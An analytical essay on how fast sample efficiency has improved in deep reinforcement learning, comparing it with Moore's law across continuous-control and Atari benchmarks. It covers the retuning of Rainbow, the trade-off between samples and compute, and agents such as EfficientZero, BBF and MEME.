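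Voelcker and colleagues show how much such details can matter. They trained SAC and two algorithms that learn a model of their environment, MBPO and ALM, on both Gym's Hopper and the Control Suite's. The suite's Hopper has an extra joint, and its episodes continue after a fall, so a fallen Hopper stays on the ground and receives no reward. SAC solved the Gym task but struggled in the suite. MBPO and ALM did at least as well as SAC in Gym but received no reward in the suite. When the researchers stopped Gym from ending episodes early, MBPO struggled but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, so this rule alone does not explain why both model-based algorithms fell behind SAC in the suite. Dorner credits MBPO with strong sample efficiency, but its advantage did not carry over to another version of the same robot.

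The published plots were also hard to interpret. Some papers measured training in "iterations" without saying how many steps each contained. In one plot, the distance from 0 to 0.5 on the horizontal axis differed from the distance from 0.5 to 1. Other papers counted episodes, which Dorner converted at 1,000 steps each, although some episodes may have ended sooner. For one algorithm on Finger Spin, he assumed that the axis was in thousands, because otherwise the result would have been several orders of magnitude better than any before it.

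Dorner also had to leave out results where the plot cut off the curve below the threshold or was too coarse near zero. These omissions affect five of the 22 combinations and may hide improvements, which would make progress look slower than it was. Leaving exploration steps out of reported totals makes progress look faster. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the reported totals for SLAC, an image-based algorithm from 2019, left out 100,000 such steps. Dorner checked how uncounted steps would affect his trends, but he assumed 10,000 of them, which changed no doubling time by more than 0.3 months.

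### Progress since 2020

One well-controlled comparison on Gym is more recent than Dorner's data. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares a new algorithm, REDQ, with SAC in the same code. REDQ trains ten critics and updates them 20 times per sample, whereas SAC trains two and updates them once. To calculate its learning target, REDQ picks two critics at random and uses the lower of their estimates, which keeps errors from building up over so many updates.

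| Gym task and threshold | Samples, SAC | Samples, REDQ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 3,500 points | 933,000 | 116,000 | 8.0× |
| Walker2D, 3,500 points | 440,000 | 141,000 | 3.1× |
| Ant, 5,000 points | 771,000 | 153,000 | 5.0× |
| Humanoid, 5,000 points | 945,000 | 255,000 | 3.7× |

SAC first appeared in January 2018, three years before REDQ, so sample efficiency doubled every 12 to 22 months. If the starting point is instead the revised version of SAC published in December 2018, it doubled every 8 to 15 months. Both rates are faster than Moore's law. Compute efficiency probably did not improve, since REDQ needs three to eight times fewer samples but performs 100 times as many critic updates per sample.

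Dorner used none of these thresholds, but Hopper at 3,000 points allows a rough check. MBPO, from June 2019, scored 1,919 after 62,000 samples and 3,131 after 125,000, so it passed 3,000 at roughly 118,000. REDQ, 19 months later, scored 3,278 after 62,000. Sample efficiency therefore improved at least 1.9-fold, a doubling time of at most about 20 months. Dorner's 8-month doubling time would have required a fivefold gain, which these figures neither confirm nor rule out.

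For control from images, DrQ provides a baseline from April 2020. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported results on the same tasks 47 months later in *EfficientZero V2*. Their algorithm learns a model of the environment and uses it to search possible actions before choosing one.

| Task | DrQ, 2020 | EfficientZero V2, 2024 | Approximate maximum gain | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
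| Walker Walk | 921 points after 500,000 steps | 889 points after 100,000 steps | 5× | 20 months |
| Cheetah Run | 660 points after 500,000 steps | 632 points after 200,000 steps | 2.5× | 36 months |

The gains are maximums because DrQ had slightly exceeded the newer algorithm's score by 500,000 steps and may have reached it earlier. They may also be too large by a factor of two. Kostrikov and colleagues count simulator steps, but Wang and colleagues have their agent repeat each action for two steps and appear to count only its decisions. If so, the gains shrink to 2.5-fold and 1.25-fold, and the doubling times rise to 36 and 146 months.

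Moore's law gives a 3.9-fold gain over the same 47 months. Only the more favourable reading of the Walker Walk result exceeds that. Dorner's trends imply much larger gains of about 46-fold on Cheetah Run at 600 points and over 5,000-fold on Walker Walk at 800. Another algorithm may have done better than EfficientZero V2, but it would have to be enormously better to match the Walker Walk trend.

Results for the same algorithm also vary between papers. After 100,000 steps on Cheetah Run from states, SAC, a 2018 algorithm, scored 228 in Kostrikov and colleagues' table but 681 in Wang and colleagues' newer table. The difference in counting might explain part of this gap, and tuning or implementation might explain the rest. In the newer table, SAC narrowly beat EfficientZero V2 (678) on this task, but across all 20 state-based tasks SAC averaged 552 points and EfficientZero V2 averaged 723.

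### Harder tasks and larger networks

Progress on the old tasks may also have slowed because researchers turned to harder ones. *Beyond Isolation* (2026), a study of how sample-efficiency techniques work together, selects 18 tasks that "remain challenging". Many recent papers concentrate on the Control Suite's dog and humanoid. *FlashSAC* (2026) lists 223 numbers in each observation of the dog and 38 in each action, whereas Walker Walk has 24 and 6.

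Algorithms that learn from states have continued to improve. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) introduced an algorithm that plans short sequences of actions with a learned model and uses the same settings for 104 tasks. *SimBa* (2024) introduced a network design that favours simple functions, so that larger networks can improve learning.

In *WIMLE*, Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026) trained several models of the environment, used them to generate imagined experience, and gave less weight to experience on which the models' predictions varied widely. On the Humanoid Run task, they report over 50% better sample efficiency than the strongest competitor. A 50% gain keeps up with Moore's law if that competitor was no more than 14 months old. On HumanoidBench, a separate set of simulated humanoid tasks, their algorithm solved 8 of 14 tasks, while SimBa's successor SimbaV2 solved 5.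 These counts cannot be converted into a doubling time.

Larger networks have become an important source of progress here, though they played little part in the Atari gains. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, found that a much larger critic helps if strong regularisation keeps it from overfitting. Theirs was the first model-free algorithm to come close to optimal behaviour on the dog and humanoid tasks. When learning from fewer samples requires a larger network, cheaper hardware contributes to progress in sample efficiency, so algorithmic progress and Moore's law are not independent.

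However, learning from fewer samples does not always require more computation. *V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapted SimBa's approach to images and compared it with DrQ-v2, the successor to DrQ. The V-Simba network learned from fewer samples, had 5.0 million weights instead of 7.2 million, and trained for a million steps in 4.8 hours instead of 5.4.

These image results from 2026 cannot extend Dorner's trends, because the papers compare scores after a fixed amount of training. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports its largest gains on the dog and humanoid, after 500,000 "environment steps". Each action is applied twice, so these correspond to a million simulator steps, whereas 500,000 environment steps in the DrQ paper meant 500,000 simulator steps. *ResWM* (Zhang and Tan, 2026) reports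 an average of 925 points on the Control Suite, against 887 for an earlier method. This close to the maximum of 1,000, a small difference in scores is a poor guide to the number of samples saved. On the Gym tasks, *FlashSAC* gives scores relative to another algorithm's performance after five million steps, which do not match Dorner's thresholds either.

Some researchers still have no reason to limit how many samples they use. *Generative Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents on Walker Walk, Cheetah Run and four other tasks for 180 million steps, using 2,048 simulators in parallel. SAC, trained on state observations, had already scored 964 out of 1,000 on Walker Walk after 500,000 steps, 1/360 as many.

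### The missing measurements on real robots

Dorner could not measure a trend on the robot benchmarks he found because researchers had used them too little. Two newer sets among them had fewer than ten citations each. In recent work, Kim et al. and Aghabozorgi et al. still justify their research partly by the cost of collecting real-world data but measure their gains in simulation.

Wang and colleagues cite work in which an algorithm from the Dreamer family, which learns from imagined experience, trained directly on physical machines. They also cite a controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of different shapes in a robot hand. At ten actions a second, that would take 116 days of uninterrupted operation, whereas the 100,000 interactions in one of their simulated benchmarks would take less than three hours. But these are different tasks, and measuring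 the rate of progress on real robots would require results from several years on the same robot, task and performance threshold.

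## Rainbow retuned to use fewer samples

An old algorithm can also learn from fewer samples if researchers change its settings. In 2019 and 2020, two papers did this with Rainbow, the 2017 combination of six improvements to DQN. The retuned Rainbow reached a low level of performance on Atari games with roughly a tenth as many samples as before, mainly because it updated its network more often. Updates take computation, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on the resources needed for an update compared with those needed for a sample.

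### Two hours of play per game

Standard Rainbow updates its network once every four samples, using a batch of 32 stored samples. It usually trains on 50 million samples per game (200 million frames), which gives 12.5 million updates. With 100,000 samples, a little under two hours of play at the game's normal speed, it makes at most 25,000 updates and learns almost nothing. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (Kielak, 2020) lists its scores on 26 games after that much play. The median is 0%, the level of random play.

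In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) updated Rainbow's network after every sample instead. They also extended its multi-step learning from 3 steps to 20, started training after 1,600 samples rather than 20,000, and used a smaller network with a higher learning rate. None of these changes was a new method, and they did not try to find the best values. After 100,000 samples, the median score on the same 26 games was 16%.

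They then undid some of the changes separately. Going back to one update every four samples hurt more than shortening the 20 steps to 5. In another test, they kept the old update frequency but made each batch four times as large, so the network processed the same amount of stored experience. The scores were significantly lower, so the number of updates mattered in itself.

Kielak went further and made eight updates per sample, 32 times the standard rate. This version also explored at random for a shorter time, and its median after 100,000 samples was 20%. But more updates did not always help. Kielak also trained the original DQN for 2.5 million samples (10 million frames) with one update per sample instead of one every four samples. It beat standard DQN on 16 of 25 games and did worse on the other nine. By the scores in Kielak's table, the median rose only from 56% to 58%.

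### The comparison with SimPLe

Both papers were responses to SimPLe, a method introduced in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019). SimPLe trains a network to predict the next screen and reward of a game, and an agent practises inside the predicted game. It generated 15.2 million imagined samples per game from about 100,000 real ones. SimPLe's median score was 10%, while a version of Rainbow that SimPLe's creators had tuned for small numbers of samples reached 2%. This looked like strong evidence that learning from few samples requires a learned model.

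The retuned versions of Rainbow removed most of that evidence. Van Hasselt and colleagues' version matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 samples. They report that it beat SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games by 100,000 samples, although the scores in their table show 16. It learned from 3.2 million replayed samples, about a fifth as many as SimPLe generated, and drawing a sample from memory takes far less computation than generating one. Kielak's version and SimPLe each won 13 games. Kielak's version trained in less than a day on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

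Using the median favours Rainbow here. SimPLe has the higher mean over the 26 games, by 37% to 29% in Kielak's table and by about the same margin in the other paper's, because it did extremely well on a few games, such as Boxing and Crazy Climber. Kielak concludes that the new methods improved only because of extra updates, but equal overall scores cannot establish that, since scores on individual games differed widely. SimPLe scored three times as many points as Kielak's Rainbow on Crazy Climber and less than a third as many on Demon Attack. The results do show that an agent can learn about as well from this little data without a model.

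The SimPLe paper had tried one update per sample when tuning its Rainbow baseline, but only on Pong and with up to a million samples, ten times the number used in the main comparison. One update every four samples came out best. The search did not include more than one update per sample.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this result. A stored sample records exactly what happened after an action, which is what a perfect model would predict. A learned model that starts from the same stored situations can therefore add errors but no information about the game. Van Hasselt and colleagues expect models to be more useful for planning from the agent's current situation, which is rarely among the stored ones. EfficientZero, a later Atari agent, uses its model in this way.

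### Did compute rise threefold?

Dorner credits the two papers with improving Rainbow's sample efficiency by more than 10×, and elsewhere cites Kielak's 32-fold increase in compute per sample. If both figures describe the same training run, total compute rose by a factor of at most 3.2.

In Kielak's results, standard Rainbow's median score was still below 16% after a million samples but above 60% after two million, so it passed the retuned version's 20% somewhere in between. The gain in sample efficiency was therefore 10- to 20-fold. Standard Rainbow makes 250,000 to 500,000 updates to reach that score. The retuned version makes 800,000, or 640,000 if the count leaves out the first 20,000 samples, which are collected before training starts. The total number of updates needed to reach the same score therefore rose between 1.3-fold and 3.2-fold. Kielak reports no change to the network or the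 batch size, so compute should have risen by about the same factor, even though the retuned version used fewer samples.

The earlier retuning seems to have saved both samples and computation. The two papers use different reference scores for human play, and on Kielak's scale the version by van Hasselt and colleagues has a median score of 11%. Standard Rainbow reached that level between 500,000 and a million samples, after 125,000 to 250,000 updates. The retuned version needed at most 100,000 samples and 100,000 updates, and its network was smaller. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different code. It suggests that some of Rainbow's settings, chosen for 50 million samples, wasted data when there was much less of it, and that they could be corrected without extra computation.

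Such checks are seldom possible. *Resource Usage Evaluation of Discrete Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Dizon-Paradis, Wormald and colleagues, 2024) notes that performance comparisons in the field rarely report running time or memory use, so repeating Dorner's study for compute would be hard using published papers alone.

### What a sample and an update cost

A simple model puts the two resources on the same scale:

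total cost = samples × (cost of one sample + updates per sample × cost of one update)

This example compares standard Rainbow trained on a million samples with Kielak's version trained on 100,000, the low end of the measured gain. Obando-Ceron and Castro estimate that Rainbow takes five GPU-days per game, which is about $10 per million updates at an illustrative price of $1 per GPU-hour. Dorner cites a simulator price of $25 per billion frames, or $0.10 per million samples at four frames each. A robot that costs $20 an hour and acts 15 times a second, as an Atari agent does, costs $370 per million samples. The example assumes that the robot's task needs the same numbers of samples and updates as the Atari game.

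| | Standard Rainbow | Retuned Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Updates | 250,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of updates | $2.50 | $8.00 |
| Cost of samples, simulator | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| **Total, simulator** | **$2.60** | **$8.01** |
| Cost of samples, robot | $370 | $37 |
| **Total, robot** | **$373** | **$45** |

Retuning triples the cost in the simulator and cuts it to about an eighth on the robot. The original and retuned versions cost the same when a million samples cost about $6, which is 60 times the simulator's price and a sixtieth of the robot's. This break-even price falls in proportion to the price of computation, so better chips make it worthwhile to save samples on more tasks.

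The saving on robot time is smaller if the robot has to wait for the computer. At the speed implied by Obando-Ceron and Castro's estimate, 800,000 updates take 7.7 hours, while the robot collects its samples in less than two. If the robot still costs $20 an hour while it waits, the retuned version costs about $160, which is less than half the cost of the standard version. A faster GPU would reduce the $160.

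Halving the number of samples halves the total cost only if the number of updates per sample stays the same. If that number doubles, the algorithm makes as many updates as before, and only the spending on samples halves. Standard Rainbow's cost would then fall from $373 to $188 on the robot, but only from $2.60 to $2.55 in the simulator. If updates per sample rise fourfold, the robot still costs only $190, while the simulator's total nearly doubles to $5.05. In general, if halving the samples requires m times as many updates per sample, it saves money when

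cost of one sample > (m − 2) × (old updates per sample) × cost of one update

Faster simulators reduce the left-hand side. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run directly on a GPU. On one GPU, these average at least a million steps a second, compared with at most 360,000 for earlier simulators on a 128-core machine. At $1 per GPU-hour, a million steps of simulation cost about 0.03 cents. An agent can train on screen images for 100 million steps in under an hour, and at a million steps a second, simulation takes less than two minutes of that. Almost all the remaining cost is the network's computation, which a faster simulator cannot reduce.

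### How samples trade against compute

The examples above compare only two settings. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured the whole trade-off for algorithms that, like DQN and SAC, learn to estimate future rewards. They trained each algorithm at several numbers of updates per sample, adjusted the batch size and learning rate to suit, and recorded how many samples it needed to reach a fixed score. For SAC on four Gym tasks, their fitted relation is

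S(u) = S_min × [1 + (u / 4.02)^(−0.69)]

Here u is the number of updates per sample, and S_min is the number of samples the algorithm would need with unlimited updates. Relative to one update per sample, this gives:

| Updates per sample | Samples | Total updates | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.45 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

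Operations rise more slowly than updates because the best batch size shrinks as updates become more frequent. With large batches, the network trains on the same stored samples too many times and overfits to them. The best learning rate also falls because many large updates can leave a network less able to learn later.

The relation also implies that even with unlimited updates, SAC would still need 28% of the samples it needs at one update per sample, a gain of at most 3.6-fold, or less than two doublings. On the DeepMind Control Suite, where Rybkin and colleagues used a newer algorithm, going from a quarter of an update per sample to eight reduces the samples needed only 2.3-fold. The same change accompanied a 10- to 20-fold gain on Atari. The tasks and algorithms differ, and so do the baselines, because Rybkin and colleagues also tuned the runs with few updates, whereas standard Rainbow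 had settings meant for far more data.

To find the best setting, they minimise compute + δ × samples, which has the same form as the cost model above. The factor δ converts samples into arithmetic operations, and they choose it to imitate actual running time. It is 10 billion for the Control Suite and 10,000 for Isaac Gym, which simulates many robots in parallel on a GPU. They therefore tested one to eight updates per sample on the Control Suite, and between one update per 1,024 samples and one per 65,536 on Isaac Gym. When a sample takes as little time as it does on Isaac Gym, low sample efficiency can be a sensible choice. The best number of updates per sample also falls as the total budget grows. On the Control Suite and Gym, quadrupling the budget roughly halves it.

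Training can also use more compute by enlarging the network. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, extended the relation to include the number of weights N:

S(u, N) = S_min + (a/u)^α + (b/N)^β

The constants a, b, α and β depend on the task and the target score. Compute grows in proportion to u × N × S, so each further reduction in samples from either source takes more compute. On four simulated humanoid tasks, raising only the number of updates took 26% more samples on average than the best mix of updates and network size at the same compute, and enlarging only the network took 11% more. The relation predicted the samples needed at previously untested, more extreme settings with an average error of 18%.

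When time matters, a larger network has another advantage over more updates. A GPU can do much of a large network's arithmetic in parallel, but it must run updates one after another because each starts from the weights the last one produced. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a larger network and only slightly more updates per sample. Many combinations of network size and updates per sample did almost equally well, so a practitioner doesn't need to find the exact best one.

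### Does tuning count as algorithmic progress?

Each of these curves describes one algorithm. Moving along a curve trades samples for compute or compute for samples, while a better algorithm shifts the whole curve so that the same number of samples requires less compute. Kielak's eight updates per sample look mostly like a move along the curve. The changes by van Hasselt and colleagues seem to have saved both samples and compute. They removed waste that had kept Rainbow above its curve.

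Dorner sees the retuned versions of Rainbow as a sign of "renewed attention" to learning from few samples rather than of conceptual progress. His Atari doubling times exclude them because researchers tested them on only 26 games and they scored far below his lowest threshold. Including such results would change the doubling times considerably. Kielak's version appeared 29 months after the original and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, which means sample efficiency doubled every 7 to 9 months. If tuning does not count as progress, there was none between the two versions, since the underlying algorithm is the same.

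The main reason to exclude tuning is that its gains run out. Anyone with a copy of Rainbow could have made eight updates per sample in 2017, and once someone has found the best value, changing that setting brings no further gain. Dorner expects diminishing returns from tuning and points out that good settings often do not carry over to new problems, whereas insights do. Finding good settings also takes samples. A lab that tried ten settings on its robot, at 100,000 samples each, would use a million, as many as the untuned algorithm needed.

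On the other hand, most algorithmic ideas could have worked years before anyone tried them. In 2017, nobody knew that Rainbow could learn from so little data, and SimPLe's creators missed it even though they looked. It is also hard to separate settings from ideas. Raising the number of updates alone can make an algorithm worse, and REDQ needed its ten critics to make 20 updates per sample work. Rybkin and colleagues have since turned part of the tuning into general rules for batch size and learning rate. They fitted these rules at one to eight updates per sample, but the rules also improved results at half an update per sample.

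Tuning should count when measuring what a practitioner can achieve at a given date, because it saves samples just as a new algorithm does. But gains from tuning are a poor basis for extrapolation, and to measure how fast researchers invent better methods, one should tune the old algorithms as carefully as the new ones. Dorner could not do this, but he argues that the distortion is probably modest. If poor tuning had greatly inflated the early sample counts, he would expect them to lie well above his trend lines, and they mostly do not. This is weak evidence, because if researchers had gradually paid more attention to sample efficiency, the lines would be steeper without the early results lying above them.

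Kielak's experiment with DQN is more direct evidence. Making four times as many updates raised DQN's median score by only two percentage points after 10 million frames, so the large gains at 400,000 frames do not extend to the higher scores that Dorner's Atari trend is based on. The experiment changed little besides the update frequency, so a better optimiser or learning rate might still have helped DQN more.

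## Atari games since 2020

Dorner's Atari data end in August 2020. His trend in the number of frames needed to match DQN continued at first. In late 2021 an agent matched DQN's median score on 26 games with one five-hundredth of the frames, which implies that sample efficiency had doubled about every nine months since 2015. Since then, scores on the standard test of learning from few samples have risen much more slowly.

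### Learning from two hours of play

That test is Atari 100k, on which SimPLe and the retuned versions of Rainbow were compared. An agent gets 100,000 steps (400,000 frames) in each of 26 games, roughly equal to the human tester's two hours of practice. The SimPLe paper, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, counted how many steps other algorithms needed to reach SimPLe's score, a measure close to Dorner's. Most later papers instead compare scores after the full 100,000 steps.

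They summarise scores on the 26 games in three ways. The mean and median use each game's average score. The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the scores of all training runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.

| Agent | Published | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | March 2019 | 44% | 14% | – |
| Rainbow, retuned by Kielak | March 2020 | 26% | 20% | – |
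| SPR | July 2020 | 70% | 42% | – |
| EfficientZero | November 2021 | 194% | 109% | over 100% |
| DreamerV3 | January 2023 | 112% | 47% | 49% |
| BBF | May 2023 | 225% | 92% | 105% |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | 146% | 37% | 64% |
| Ensemble Q-learning agent | August 2026 | 180% | 105% | 107% |

The means and medians up to EfficientZero are from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), and the scores from 2023 onwards are from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Small differences between the two sets mean little, because papers report different scores even for the same agent. SimPLe's mean is 44% here, 37% in Kielak's table and 33% in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025).

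SPR added a second task to Rainbow, predicting how the network's internal representation of the screen will change over the next few steps. Rewards can be rare, but the agent can check its predictions against a new screen at every step, so it learns more from each sample.

EfficientZero applied a similar idea to MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to search through possible sequences of actions before each move. MuZero trains this model only on rewards, estimated values and the search's choices, and 100,000 steps provide too little of this data to make the model accurate. Ye and colleagues therefore also trained the model to predict the state that the network computes from the actual next screen, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step.

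The second change concerns the timing of rewards. If a Pong player stands still while the ball approaches, it is easy to predict that the player will lose the point but hard to predict on exactly which step. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps, so it doesn't have to get the timing right. The third change corrects for old experience, which records what a weaker version of the agent did. The older a stored sequence is, the fewer of its rewards EfficientZero uses. It estimates the rest by running a new search with the current network. The median score falls from 109% to 34% without the state predictions, to 55% without the reward totals, and to 84% without the correction for old experience.

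BBF (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023, *Bigger, Better, Faster*) reached a similar level without search. It replaces DQN's three-layer image network with a 15-layer one and makes each layer four times as wide. It also makes eight updates per sample, 32 times DQN's rate. Updating a network this often tends to make it overfit its early experience, so every 40,000 updates BBF moves the weights of the image layers halfway towards random values and resets the later layers completely. It also keeps SPR's prediction task. These measures are essential to the larger network, since enlarging the network of BBF's predecessor, SR-SPR, made its performance collapse.

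EfficientZero V2 (2024) extended EfficientZero to continuous control. Wang and colleagues report that it surpassed or closely matched the previous best result in each domain they tested, including Atari.

The 2026 agent in the last row of the table addresses errors in Q-learning itself. When an action earns a reward, the network also raises its estimate for the same action in the similar situation that follows. The learning target uses the highest estimate for that next situation, which now tends to be the one for the same action, and this raises the estimate further. Chen and colleagues restrict this feedback, combine the estimates of several networks, and reset weights when a few grow much larger than the rest.

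### Testing the trend

DQN's median on these 26 games was 96% after 200 million frames per game. EfficientZero's was 109% after 400,000. If 400,000 frames count as the requirement for matching DQN, sample efficiency rose 500-fold in the 81 months from February 2015 to November 2021:

T = 81 × ln 2 / ln 500 = 9.0 months

Moore's law would have given a tenfold gain. Dorner's main fit for DQN's score, which has a doubling time of 10.8 months, would have given a 181-fold gain, reducing the requirement to 1.1 million frames. EfficientZero did somewhat better than Dorner's fit predicted.

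However, gwern (2021) points out in a post on EfficientZero that DQN can also be set up to use far fewer samples. If retuning had cut DQN's sample use about tenfold, as it did Rainbow's, the 500-fold gain would shrink to 50-fold and the doubling time would rise to 14 months. Progress would match Moore's law only if a well-tuned DQN could have reached its final score in about 4.2 million frames. This seems unlikely, since the improved Q-learning method of He et al. (2016) took 10 million frames to reach a slightly higher median score on 49 games.

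The 500-fold figure also includes gains from the period that Dorner had studied. In October 2017, Rainbow matched DQN's median score on 57 games after 7 million frames. The remaining factor of about 17 took another 49 months, a doubling time of 12 months. This doubling time is rough because it combines a result on 57 games with one on 26.

The benchmark's creators also chose 26 games on which SimPLe or Rainbow did well, a choice Korkmaz (2026) criticises in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*. They left out Montezuma's Revenge and other games where rewards are hard to find. An agent that matches DQN on the selected games might still need far more frames to match it on the rest.

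Schwarzer and colleagues tested this by training BBF on 55 games. They made the games less predictable by having the environment repeat the previous action 25% of the time. The 29 games outside the benchmark were much harder for both BBF and DQN. On those games and on the 26 in the benchmark, BBF after 400,000 frames roughly matched DQN after 500 times as many. The choice of games thus greatly affects the scores but has little effect on the measured gain in sample efficiency.

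The paper gives inconsistent figures for this gain. Elsewhere it compares BBF's two hours of play with 256 hours for DQN, a gain of only 128-fold. A version of BBF that uses less compute, with two updates per sample, passed DQN's final score before 800,000 frames, a gain of at least 250-fold. Even the lowest of these figures implies a doubling time well below 24 months.

| Comparison | Games | Gain | Months | Doubling time |
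|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN to EfficientZero | 26 | 500× | 81 | 9 months |
| DQN to BBF | 55 | 128× to 500× | 99 | 11 to 14 months |
| Rainbow to BBF | 55 | 20× | 67 | 16 months |

The last row uses a different threshold, Rainbow's score after 80 million frames. The version of BBF that uses less compute reached it within 4 million. This comparison covers only progress after Rainbow, and both agents played the same 55 games under the same rules. The doubling time is 16 months, within Dorner's range of 10 to 18 months for Atari. Moore's law would have given a 6.9-fold gain over the same period. As with Dorner's thresholds, Rainbow's flattening training curve may exaggerate the gain. If Rainbow had effectively reached its score after 40 million frames, the doubling time would be 20 months. If the 80 million figure were three times too high, it would be about 24 months.

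### Beating the human baseline on every game

By early 2020, MuZero had scored above the human baseline on 51 of the 57 games, and an earlier agent, R2D2, had done so on 52. On the remaining games, they often learned almost nothing. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, a player may need hundreds of correct actions to earn a first reward. In Skiing, the reward comes only at the end of the run, and each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, so the agent has to work out which of its many earlier moves added time.

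*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, March 2020) presented the first agent to beat the baseline on all 57 games. The agent receives an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It trains 32 strategies that give different weights to this extra reward and to rewards further in the future, and a separate controller learns which strategy to use at each stage of training. The agent needed 78 billion frames to beat the baseline on every game.

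Agent57's successor, MEME, did the same with 390 million frames 30 months later. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos et al., 2022) describes several changes that sped up learning. MEME trains all its strategies on every sample, whereas Agent57 trained only the strategy that had collected the sample. MEME also reuses stored samples more often. DQN and Agent57 calculate their learning targets with an older copy of the network, which is stable but delays the spread of new information. MEME uses the current network and ignores updates that would push its estimates too far from the older copy's.

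A 200-fold gain in 30 months means a doubling time of 3.9 months. But the frame count for all 57 games depends only on the game that takes longest. On individual games, MEME needed 63 times fewer frames on average, which gives a doubling time of 5 months. The median gain was 35-fold, or 6 months per doubling. Individual gains ranged from 9-fold on Road Runner to 721-fold on Skiing. Even the 9-fold gain means a doubling time of 9.5 months, which is much faster than Moore's law.

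These figures describe one improvement to one agent, so they are weak evidence of the usual rate of progress. Agent57's creators wanted to show that a single algorithm could beat the baseline in every game, whereas MEME's creators, some of whom had also worked on Agent57, wanted to reduce the number of frames. The first success at a difficult task often leaves room for a large gain in efficiency that cannot be repeated at the same rate. The calculation also ends on the day of the improvement. If MEME's record still stood in December 2026, the average doubling time since Agent57 would be 10.6 months.

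### Slower progress after EfficientZero

On Atari 100k, the best median score rose from 14% in March 2019 to 109% in November 2021, when EfficientZero was released. BBF, released 18 months later, had a lower median than EfficientZero and a mean only 16% higher. Chen and colleagues' 2026 agent has an interquartile mean only 2% above BBF's, and it beats the human baseline on 14 of the 26 games, the same number as EfficientZero. It may not hold the record, because the paper's comparison leaves out both versions of EfficientZero.

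The benchmark fixes the number of samples, so slower growth in scores does not translate directly into a doubling time. If sample efficiency had kept doubling every 10.8 months after EfficientZero, as in Dorner's trend, an agent in August 2026 would have needed about 2,600 steps, or three minutes of play, to match EfficientZero. At the rate of Moore's law, it would have needed 19,000 steps, or 21 minutes. Chen and colleagues' agent used all 100,000 steps and reached a slightly lower median than EfficientZero. The closest evidence of learning from less data comes from a version of BBF that uses less compute, which needed at most 50,000 steps to overtake the final scores of DreamerV3 and several other agents. DreamerV3's final IQM was only 49%, so this is far from reaching human level in three minutes.

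Other recent gains have been small or have taken much more computation. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) averaged the estimates of five BBF networks. This raised the IQM from 84% to 96% at two updates per sample, but took about eight times as much computation. A single BBF network of about the same total size reached only 72% and took 14 times as much. In Chen and colleagues' table, BBF reaches 105% with eight updates per sample, only four times as many.

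Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, trained agents to predict the next screen and which parts of the screen will change. They report gains of 10% to 45% over strong agents that learn a model of the game. A 45% gain on DreamerV3's mean of 112% would give 162%, less than EfficientZero's 194%. Burchi and Timofte list a mean of 134% for their 2025 agent, whose main advance was on a different game, Crafter.

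Compute efficiency kept improving between EfficientZero and BBF, although sample efficiency hardly changed. EfficientZero trained for about 8.5 hours per game on four GPUs and 512 CPU cores, while BBF took 10 hours on half a GPU and one CPU core. Schwarzer and colleagues estimate that BBF used at most a quarter of the compute for similar performance, which means compute efficiency doubled every nine months or less between the two papers.

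One forecaster expected other agents to beat EfficientZero by at least 25% within 3 to 24 months, toward the early end of that range. A little over a year later, EfficientZero still held the record, and he marked his prediction wrong. BBF appeared before the 24 months were up, but its mean score was only 16% higher. His other prediction, that researchers would turn to agents tested on many kinds of tasks, was more accurate. DreamerV3, for example, learned to mine a diamond in Minecraft with the same algorithm it used to play Atari.

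In a 2016 survey, which Matthew Barnett mentioned in the comments on gwern's post, experts gave even odds that by 2021 an agent would beat human novices on half of the Atari games after only 20 minutes of play. gwern guessed that EfficientZero reached about 30% of the professional tester's score in that time. Whether this fulfilled the forecast depends on how well a novice plays, which the survey did not define.

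In November 2021 the AI safety researchers Christiano and Yudkowsky debated whether EfficientZero was a sudden jump. Yudkowsky argued that a three- to tenfold jump in sample efficiency would count against Christiano's view that AI progress is mostly gradual. Christiano replied that the field had perhaps improved fourfold, twofold and fourfold in three successive years, so another fourfold gain was not very surprising. His guesses amount to a 32-fold gain in three years, or a doubling every seven months.

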